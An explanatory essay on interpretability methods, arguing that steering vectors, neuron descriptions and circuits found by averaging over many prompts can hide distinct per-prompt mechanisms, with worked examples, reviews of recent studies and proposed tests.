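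1. Write a question with two possible answers, only one of which shows the trait, such as a choice between $10 now and $100 after a week.
2. Run the model on the question followed by the answer that shows the trait, and record the activation at the answer token in one chosen layer. Do the same with the other answer.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first to get the question's difference vector.
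4. Repeat this for a few hundred questions and average the difference vectors.

For n questions, the direction is

v = (1/n) × Σ [a(question i, answer with the trait) − a(question i, answer without it)]

where a is the recorded activation. To steer the model, researchers add λ × v to its activations in the same layer while it answers new questions. The number λ sets the strength, and a negative λ should weaken the trait.

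If steering shifts the answers as intended on average, that supports a claim about the average effect, but not the claim about mechanism that the model has one direction for the trait. The steering direction is the average activation with the trait minus the average activation without it, so shuffling which answers are paired together would leave it unchanged. Like Robinson's regional totals, it therefore doesn't show what happens within any one question.

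### What the average can hide

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the difference vectors for two questions were (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their mean is (1, 0). Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, and is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Each question's vector has a cosine similarity of only 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 with the mean. The part along the mean accounts for 1 of the vector's squared length of 10, or 10%. If changing the answer to a question requires adding that question's own vector, adding the mean moves the activation only a tenth of the way.

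Adding more questions of the same two kinds doesn't bring the mean direction closer to a typical question's vector. With 900 questions, each equally likely to be of either kind, the second number in the mean will typically be within about 0.1 of zero. Another 900 questions would give almost the same direction, and its cosine with a typical question's vector would still be about 0.32.

The averaged direction also depends on the mix of questions. If 80% of the questions have the vector (1, 3) and the rest have (1, −3), the mean is (1, 1.8). Its cosine is 0.98 with the common vector and −0.68 with the rare one, so steering along the mean pushes the rare kind of question the wrong way. This happens whenever one kind makes up more than about 56% of the questions.

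A direction found by averaging difference vectors over a set of questions will always appear to work on average for those questions. The average dot product between the vectors and their mean equals the squared length of the mean, so it can't be negative, however much the vectors disagree. Success on new questions is better evidence, but averaging over new questions with the same mix can hide the same disagreement.

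A low cosine with the mean doesn't prove there are two kinds of question, though. Every vector might instead contain the common part (1, 0) plus three units of unrelated detail, such as the question's topic, in a direction that differs for each question. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. Comparing the questions' vectors with one another distinguishes the two cases.

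| Difference vectors | Cosine of each vector with the mean | Cosines between pairs of vectors |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 1 |
| Two equally common kinds, (1, 3) and (1, −3) | 0.32 | 1 within a kind, −0.8 between kinds |
| A common part plus unrelated details | 0.32 | About 0.1 for every pair |

The difference between a precise direction and a representative one also matters for concept activation vectors, a related method popular for image models. Each vector separates the activations for examples of a concept, such as pictures of stripes, from those for N random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the variance of these vectors falls roughly as 1/N, including when researchers calculate them as a difference in means.

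In this result, the number of random pictures grows while the examples of the concept stay the same. The vector therefore converges to the direction that separates these particular striped pictures from pictures in general, and a different set of striped pictures might give a different direction. Wenkmann and Garreau cite Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that vectors for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they come from different datasets.

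Researchers often summarise the vector's influence on a class, such as zebras, as the share of the class's pictures for which moving along the vector raises the model's score for that class. They usually treat a share near 0.5 as no consistent effect, but it could mean either that the concept has no influence on any zebra picture or that it strongly raises the score for half of them and strongly lowers it for the rest.

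### Steering one question at a time

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to report how the effect of steering varies from question to question. They used 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them about a model's opinions, personality or attitude to its own goals. For each dataset, they calculated a direction from one set of questions and tested it on others at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

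They measured the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. This difference is the logarithm of the odds of one answer over the other. They defined steerability as the slope of this difference against steering strength. A positive slope means that steering works as intended.

In every dataset, the slopes for individual questions varied widely and some were negative. In several datasets, steering moved almost half of the questions the wrong way. A direction with no real influence could produce a similar share by causing tiny random shifts, so the share means little without the size of the effects. The datasets whose slopes formed two separate clusters, including the one on immediate rewards, are stronger evidence of real differences between questions. In some of these datasets, one cluster was negative.

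Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain why the slopes differ, since a model's logits are practically identical each time it receives the same input. The format of the answers explains part of the variation. Tan and colleagues randomised whether answer A or B showed the trait, so that the direction would not simply be a direction for "A", but steering was still more effective for one letter than for the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. In some datasets, the letters and the choice between "yes" and "no" explained much of the variation in slopes, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

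The datasets that were easy to steer in Llama 2 7B Chat also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. If so, the claim that a model has a direction for short-term thinking is partly a claim about the questions in the dataset. But the two models might also have learned similar internal structures from similar text, which could produce the same correlation.

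They also tested the directions after adding text that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Datasets that had been easy to steer usually stayed easy, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Directions tended to transfer less well when the added text changed the model's ordinary behaviour more, though only weakly. This matters in practice because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

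### Does disagreement between vectors explain the failures?

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the difference vectors themselves, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 such datasets. Braun calculated each direction from 250 questions and tested it on 500. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

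For each dataset, Braun calculated the average cosine between the difference vectors and their mean. Datasets with higher averages had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Steering also worked better when the activations with and without the trait formed well-separated groups along the steering direction.

A second measure divides the average length of the difference vectors by the length of their mean, which shows how much the vectors cancel out when averaged. The ratio is 1 if all the vectors are identical and 3.2 for the pair (1, 3) and (1, −3). It was near 2 for the most steerable datasets, so the mean accounts for at most about a quarter of the vectors' squared length in those datasets. It was above 4 for the least steerable ones, where the mean accounts for at most about 6%.

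Even a ratio of 4 indicates some real agreement between the questions' vectors, because Braun used 500 questions for this measure, and 500 unrelated vectors of equal length would give a ratio of about 22. The least steerable datasets have a common direction, but it is a small part of each question's vector.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction can't represent the behaviour well. The correlations fit this explanation, but like Robinson's, they compare whole groups. Within a dataset, the questions that steering moves the wrong way may not be the ones whose own vectors are poorly aligned with the mean. Testing this would require calculating a difference vector for each test question and comparing it with steering's effect on that question.

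Even for the difficult datasets, a standard method called linear discriminant analysis found a direction that completely separated the activations with the trait from those without it. This doesn't establish that a better direction exists, because the same 1,000 activations were used to find the direction and to check the separation. Checking whether the direction tracks the trait would require new activations, since in a space with 4,096 dimensions some straight boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

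The study also shows that a stable direction may not be reliable. For most of the 36 datasets, the direction calculated from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the direction calculated from all 500. Directions for easily steered behaviours stabilised fastest, but directions for many of the other behaviours also stabilised.

### More agreement without better steering

If disagreement between vectors causes the failures, making the vectors agree should reduce them. Braun tried seven ways of writing the prompts used to calculate a direction, using different combinations of an instruction to show or avoid the trait, five worked examples, and the answer itself.

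Instructions made the vectors much more similar. When the prompts had an instruction but no answer, ten pairs were enough to give almost the same direction as the full data for most datasets. But steering with these directions was no more reliable. For each of the seven kinds of prompt, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of the test questions.

The difference vectors probably agree because the pairs use similar instructions. When one prompt in every pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it, each vector includes the difference between those two instructions, so the vectors may agree even if the questions have little in common. High agreement is therefore good evidence of a common direction only if nothing in the prompts forces it.

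The seven kinds of prompt also produced different directions for the same behaviour. The cosines between these directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, although the directions had similar average effects. They differed partly because the recorded activation helps the model produce whatever follows the answer when the prompt includes the answer, and the answer itself when it doesn't.

This result weakens the claim that the model has one direction for each trait, but doesn't refute it. The vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but they share the component (1, 0), which could produce the whole steering effect. A tester could check this by steering with only the part that the seven directions share. If that works as well as the full directions, the differences between them don't matter for steering.

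Across datasets, many of the correlations between the effects of the seven directions were above 0.8. The correlations varied much more across individual questions, and some were negative. A tester who switched to another kind of prompt would usually get similar dataset averages, but might find that steering failed on different questions.

### The neuron that seemed to recognise songs

A description of a single neuron, which is one of the numbers in an activation, can depend on the dataset in the same way. To describe a neuron, researchers often run many sentences through a model, pick the ten or so that give the neuron its highest values, and look for something those sentences have in common.

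*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) compared the sentences that most activated individual neurons across different datasets in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences among 164,246 questions from Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in a set from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those in a collection of novels described characters taking objects out of pockets or cases. Someone who had used only the Quora questions might have concluded that the neuron responds to songs.

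To see how common this was, the researchers showed people sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Two people judged each set without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest values for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Highest values along a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| At random | 4 of 29 (14%) |

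The patterns in the sentences that most activated a neuron usually changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear theme in the top sentences is weak evidence that a neuron or direction has a special role in the model.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. The four datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region in each dataset. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the top ten sentences are often neighbours and share a theme even when no direction corresponds to it. Finally, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there, and one person found patterns at almost three times the rate of another.

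Some relationships between neurons and words hold across datasets, but most of those found in one dataset don't. The researchers also examined how often 915 common words appeared as a neuron's value rose. In any one dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It did so in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, and for 1.6% it moved the same way in all four. If the patterns in the four datasets were unrelated, about 0.06% of pairs would be expected to move the same way in all four.

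*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) explains another problem with looking only at the top sentences, which is that a description that is too broad can score as well as the correct one. Suppose a neuron responds to pets, and the test uses pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The three pictures that activate the neuron all show pets, which are also animals, so "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score if only those three are checked. A measure that uses all six pictures can separate the two descriptions. One such measure divides the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description by the number that do either. It gives 1 for "pet", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.67 for "dog".

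Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such measures by making correct descriptions worse. In the first test, they doubled the number of inputs that a description covered by adding random ones. In the second, they removed half of the correct inputs. A sound measure should fall in both tests. Only five passed both, including ordinary correlation and the overlap measure used for the pets. The score based only on the most activating inputs didn't fall for any neuron in the first test.

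A better measure would have shown whether other questions about songs left neuron 221 inactive. But if it were calculated only on Quora questions, it would still have missed the historical dates. A tester needs inputs from the neuron's whole range of values and from more than one dataset.

### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) use averaged directions to monitor and control a chatbot's character traits, such as sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. To find the direction for a trait, they ask a model the same questions under instructions that encourage the trait and instructions that discourage it, and drop the answers that don't follow the instructions. They then average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer and over the answers in each set, and subtract the average for the "discourage" set from the average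 for the "encourage" set.

As in Braun's thesis, the instructions are a shared context that could make the difference vectors point in similar directions. Dropping the answers that didn't follow the instruction also removes cases in which the model reacted differently, which may make the trait look more uniform than it is.

For each prompt, Chen and colleagues measure how far the activation just before the answer lies along the direction, and compare this with how strongly the answer shows the trait. The two are closely related across all the prompts, but mainly because instructions that encourage the trait differ so much from those that discourage it. The relationship is weaker among prompts with the same type of instruction. The direction is therefore better at detecting an obvious instruction to flatter the user than at predicting which ordinary question will get a flattering answer.

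Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use averaging to find a direction for a model's whole persona. They have a model play a few hundred characters and average its activations for each one. The axis is the difference between the average for the model's default assistant and the average over the characters, so it depends on which characters are included. A consultant is more like an assistant than a ghost is, and a list with more consultants and fewer ghosts could give a different axis. Recalculating the axis from random halves of the list, and then from professions alone, would show how much the choice of characters matters.

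The researchers also track a model's position on the axis from message to message. It stays near the assistant end in conversations about coding, but tends to drift away in emotional conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. These results form part of a response profile. In one use of the axis, the researchers adjust an activation only when it falls outside the assistant's normal range, and then move it back. Adding a fixed vector would push every activation by the same amount, including those that needed no correction.

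### The case for averaging

Someone who calculates a difference in means could reply that disagreement between the vectors is the reason for averaging them. Each question's topic, wording and answer letter affect its difference vector. Averaging should cancel these effects and leave what the questions have in common. An early version of steering used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and the later method averaged over hundreds of pairs to get a cleaner direction.

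This defence is right if the rest of each vector has nothing to do with the trait. If the model's answer depends only on the first of the two numbers, (1, 0) has the same effect as (1, 3), and the cosine of 0.32 between them doesn't matter. If the second number also affects the answer, averaging has removed something that matters. We can't tell which is true from the vectors alone.

The average may also be more stable. The ranking of datasets by steerability was similar in two models and with seven kinds of prompt, while the effects on single questions were much harder to reproduce. Instructions produced high agreement but didn't make steering more reliable, so the geometry of single examples may predict less than it seems to. A researcher can use dataset averages to learn which behaviours are generally easier to steer, but they are less useful to a company that needs steering to make a chatbot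 refuse every dangerous request.

### Tests that can decide

Four tests can help distinguish a common direction from the alternatives. Each gives different results depending on what produced the average.

| Test | One common direction plus unrelated details | Several kinds of prompt with different directions | A feature of the prompt format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosines between pairs of difference vectors | Small and positive for nearly all pairs | High within a kind, low or negative between kinds | High for nearly all pairs |
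| Effect of steering on each new prompt | Same sign for nearly all | Depends on the kind of prompt | Same sign, but only in that format |
| A separate direction for each cluster | No better than the overall mean | Better on new prompts from the same cluster | No better than the overall mean |
| Prompts of a new kind | The direction still works | It works for some kinds | It stops working |

Real results may be a mixture of these. Each vector's cosine with the mean needs a baseline, because the vector is part of the mean and so tends to point slightly towards it. With 250 unrelated vectors of equal length, the average cosine would be about 0.06. Comparing each vector with the mean of all the others removes this effect.

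The second test is the most direct, since it measures how the direction changes the model's behaviour. The tester should report the size of the effects as well as how many have the wrong sign, and compare the effects with those of random directions of the same length. For free-form answers, the tester also needs repeated runs with and without steering.

Clustering methods will divide almost any data into groups, so the tester should find the clusters with one half of the prompts and test them on the other half. It also helps to check what the prompts in each cluster have in common. If one cluster contains the prompts with answer A and the other contains those with answer B, the split probably comes from the format rather than from two forms of the trait.

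For the last test, the new prompts should differ from the original ones in whatever the originals had in common. For example, a direction calculated from two-option questions could be tried on open questions, and one calculated from prompts with instructions could be tried on conversations that have none.

Adding a direction that passes all four tests can change the behaviour, but the model may normally produce that behaviour in another way. To find out, researchers can remove the part of each activation that lies along the direction and check whether the behaviour disappears on each prompt. If it disappears on only some prompts, the model has more than one way to produce it.

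## Testing circuits found by averaging over prompts

To find out how a model performs a task, researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out the task. They usually find it by averaging over many prompts, then describe it as the model's way of doing the task. The average alone can't support this claim about mechanism, because different prompts for the same task may rely on different connections.

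### How circuit discovery works

A language model's layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Each component takes the outputs of earlier components as input, and researchers count each of these links as a connection. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 32,491 connections, and Llama 3.1 8B has about a million.

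One popular test task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers typically find a circuit for it in four steps:

1. Pair each prompt with an altered version that removes the clue, for example by replacing the second "John" with a new name.
2. Give every connection an attribution score on every prompt. The score estimates how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" would change if that connection alone carried its activation from the altered prompt.
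3. Average each connection's scores over the dataset, and keep the connections whose averages are furthest from zero.
4. Run the model with altered activations on all the other connections, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

The last step gives the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

Each term is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, and the baseline is this difference when every connection carries altered activations. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the baseline. Values can fall outside this range. Researchers usually aim for at least 0.8.

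The third step assumes that one mechanism serves the whole dataset. Suppose half of the prompts use template A and half use template B.

| Connection | Score with template A | Score with template B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A cut-off of 0.4 on the averages keeps all three connections, but neither template uses all three. Keeping only the connection with the highest average leaves number 3 and drops each template's most important connection. A connection that scored 0.9 with one template and −0.9 with the other would average zero and disappear from the circuit.

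The faithfulness test doesn't reveal the mixture. If the scores add up, the three-connection circuit reproduces all of the behaviour with either template. If 90% of the prompts use template A, the averages become 0.81, 0.09 and 0.5, so the same cut-off drops connection 2. The remaining circuit reproduces all of the behaviour with template A but only 36% (0.5 / 1.4) with template B. Its average over the dataset is still 94%, well above the usual target.

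### One circuit for two tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created such mixtures deliberately. One task was addition. In another, the prompt stated which of two boxes held a key and which held a rose, for example, and the model had to name the object in one of them. They found circuits for each task separately and for an equal mixture of the two, always keeping the top 5% of connections. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

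| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works for the other task, but the mixed circuit works for both. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the boxes circuit and 28% from both. Someone who saw only the last row could mistake this combination of two circuits for a general mechanism.

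These shares also show that the method only loosely determines which connections make up a circuit. The mixed circuit and the addition circuit are the same size, but only 43% of the mixed circuit's connections are also in the addition circuit. The mixed circuit therefore lacks more than half of the addition circuit's connections, yet it is no less faithful on addition, so the missing connections were either unnecessary or replaceable.

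With this scoring method, the mixed circuits worked for both tasks in all ten combinations of model and task pair tested. A cruder method gave the same pattern in seven of nine combinations. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on boxes, so averaging can also produce a circuit that favours one task and fails on the other.

### Several versions of one task

Researchers are more likely to overlook different mechanisms within one task than to mix addition and boxes by accident, so Rai and colleagues also wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the wording, the length or the kind of names. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on other versions of the same task. A transfer failed if the circuit was less faithful on the other version than that version's own circuit, by more than a margin for chance. The table counts pairs of versions across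 three models.

| Task | Transfer works both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeating a sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven failures in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. The most consistent failures came from replacing names with letters, as in "Person X and Person Y", and occurred in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the shortfalls were 27 and 13 percentage points.

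The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret, because a circuit can fail by only a small amount. No addition circuit fell short by more than about 3 points, yet two of the five addition pairs still count as one-way. The margin also accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, so another circuit from the same version might have fallen short too.

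Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. Their method records which connections matter on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar records, and finds a circuit for each cluster. When they mixed prompts from different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. In the seven pairs of versions where circuits failed to transfer in either direction, 87% to 100% of the prompts fell into clusters dominated by one version, compared with 50% for random groups.

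For the other pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The researchers also had to set the number of clusters within a task by hand, because their automatic rule typically found ten when there were only two or three versions. They treat the clusters as hypotheses to test, not established mechanisms.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) avoided averaging by finding a separate circuit for each prompt. They gave GPT-2 small 1,000 prompts such as "The book on the table", which should be followed by a singular verb. The prompts' templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They also found template-dependent circuits in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks.

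Wu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express a task in endlessly many templates. But the templates in this example needed only two groups, so the number of circuits doesn't have to grow with the number of templates. Low overlap between the two groups' circuits also doesn't show whether one group's circuit would work on the other group's prompts. In one case, however, Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

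### How splitting a dataset can create differences

Two circuits can differ substantially even when they come from the same kind of prompt and use the same kind of mechanism. Suppose a task requires ten essential connections, plus one from each of ten interchangeable pairs. Each circuit then has 20 connections, and which member of each pair it includes depends on chance differences in the data. Two such circuits will share the ten essential connections and about five others, or about 15 of the 25 connections that appear in either circuit, an overlap of about 0.6. A researcher could split the prompts into ten arbitrary groups and find ten different circuits, each of which works for every group.

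Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for this effect in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". Four conditions each used words from a different band of frequency in the training data, and a control condition mixed the bands. With three separate sets of prompts per condition for each model, this gave 75 circuits.

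The method goes through connections one at a time, removing each one if that changes the model's output by less than a threshold. It doesn't rank them by averaged attribution scores. If two routes do the same job, the model can lose either one with little effect, but the other then becomes essential. A slight difference between datasets can determine which route the method removes.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those found in only one condition, and measured how much accuracy rose. The last column below shows the gain on the other conditions as a share of the gain on that condition.

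| Model | Overlap of circuits from the same condition | Overlap of circuits from different conditions | Gain on other conditions as a share of own gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |
| Small models with two known mechanisms | 0.79 | 0.21 | −6% |

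In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits found for the same kind of word overlap by only 0.39, while a circuit for rare words and one for common words overlap by about 0.37. The difference is larger than chance would explain, but tiny compared with the variation between repeats. Someone who found only one circuit for each kind of word would see just the 0.37 overlap and might conclude that the model has a special circuit for rare words. Of the connections that seemed specific to one kind of word, 87% to 93% appeared in only one of the three circuits found for that kind.

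The models still share a core set of connections. Those common to all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest share in the largest model. Connections that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters.

The last row of the table checks that the method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models either to copy from the prompt or to recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. They switched off groups of components directly and confirmed that six of these models used separate parts for copying and recall. The circuits for the two tasks hardly overlapped, and the connections specific to one didn't help with the other. This shows that the tests can detect two very separate mechanisms, but not that they would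 detect two that share most of their parts.

In an interchange test, the researchers also replaced the model's activation on one prompt with its activation on a prompt from another frequency band, then checked whether the model gave the second prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band worked no better. These figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was late in the network in every model, so the model may already have computed the answer by then. The result shows that the bands represent answers in the same form, but two different mechanisms could produce that form.

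In this study, Pythia-1.4B's circuits transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than the reverse, although their average accuracy was almost the same on other conditions (86%) as on their own (88%). Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words kept more connections. When they repeated the experiment with singular and plural verbs, the difference was reversed in four of the five models. The evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore stronger than the evidence that any one circuit can replace another.

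### Where the findings agree

The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Rai and colleagues' results match those of Bayat Makou and colleagues on copying tasks, since all nine pairs of versions that involved repeating a sequence transferred both ways. On verbs, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept one sentence template and changed how common the nouns were. They found that connections specific to one frequency band were 94% to 99% as useful on the others. Wu and colleagues changed the template and found two groups of circuits with almost nothing in common.

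The model seems to use mostly the same mechanism when the words within a template change, but sometimes uses a different one when the template itself changes. Switching from names to letters may not be an exception, because it also puts the word "Person" before every letter, which could give the model another pattern to use.

Some of the disagreement comes from the measures, because Wu and colleagues rely mainly on overlap, which is a poor guide to whether a circuit will transfer. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer in either direction. Even two circuits found on separate halves of one version's prompts overlapped by only 0.58.

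Whether a circuit appears to transfer can also depend on whether it is tested for faithfulness or accuracy. Suppose the right answer's logit is normally 5 higher than the wrong one's, the baseline difference is zero, and a circuit keeps 60% of that lead. The right answer is still ahead by 3, so accuracy doesn't fall, but faithfulness drops to 0.6. Rai and colleagues could count this as a failed transfer, while Bayat Makou and colleagues, who mostly measured accuracy, would count it as a success.

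The one-way results remain unexplained. The size difference that Bayat Makou and colleagues point to can't explain Rai and colleagues' 86 pairs, because those circuits all kept the same share of connections. One mechanism might include the other, or the two might partly overlap.

All this evidence comes from small models and simple tasks. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and each task's answer was a single word, number or symbol. We don't know whether a frontier model has one circuit or many for something as varied as refusing dangerous requests.

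### How to test for one mechanism or several

A tester who wants to know whether two groups of prompts share a mechanism can proceed as follows:

1. Find a circuit at least three times within each group, with new prompts each time. As with other rerun baselines, the overlap between these repeats shows how much difference to expect from chance.
2. Compare circuits from different groups, using the same method and circuit size. Only a difference clearly larger than the one between repeats needs an explanation.
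3. Test every circuit on new prompts from both groups, and report each direction separately. A circuit transfers if it does about as well as repeats from the group being tested.
4. Swap activations between the groups at several layers, including the middle of the network, where the model is still working out its answer.
5. Remove the connections that only one group's circuits contain, and see which group's behaviour suffers.

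The repeats take a lot of computing time. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time for their main experiment, and they recommend at least five repeats for models with a billion parameters or more. Better scoring can reduce the noise. Wu and colleagues introduce a method that tracks how each activation changes as the input moves from the altered prompt to the original. Across repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, its circuits overlapped about as much as the standard method's, or more.

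During the transfer tests, all connections outside the circuit should carry altered activations. Many studies instead leave every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit unaltered. In Pythia-1.4B, this more lenient test raised the shared core's measured accuracy by 85 percentage points, so an incomplete circuit looked almost perfect.

Measuring faithfulness prompt by prompt can reveal failures that don't show up in the average, but the value for a single prompt can be misleading. If the full model's output barely changes between a prompt and its altered version, the formula divides by a number close to zero. On one of Wu and colleagues' prompts, a circuit of 31 connections had a faithfulness within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, while a larger circuit missed it by about 80. Also reporting the raw difference in the model's output shows whether such a result is a real failure.

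If the circuits transfer as well as repeats do, the swaps work in the middle layers, and no removal harms one group much more than the other, a single mechanism is the best explanation. Transfer alone isn't enough, because a circuit can contain two mechanisms. In the example with two templates, the three-connection circuit works perfectly for both. Removing connection 1 reduces the behaviour by 64% on template A and has no effect on template B, while removing connection 2 does the reverse. Removing connection 3 reduces the behaviour by 36% on both. The templates therefore share one connection, but each depends mainly on a separate connection of its own.
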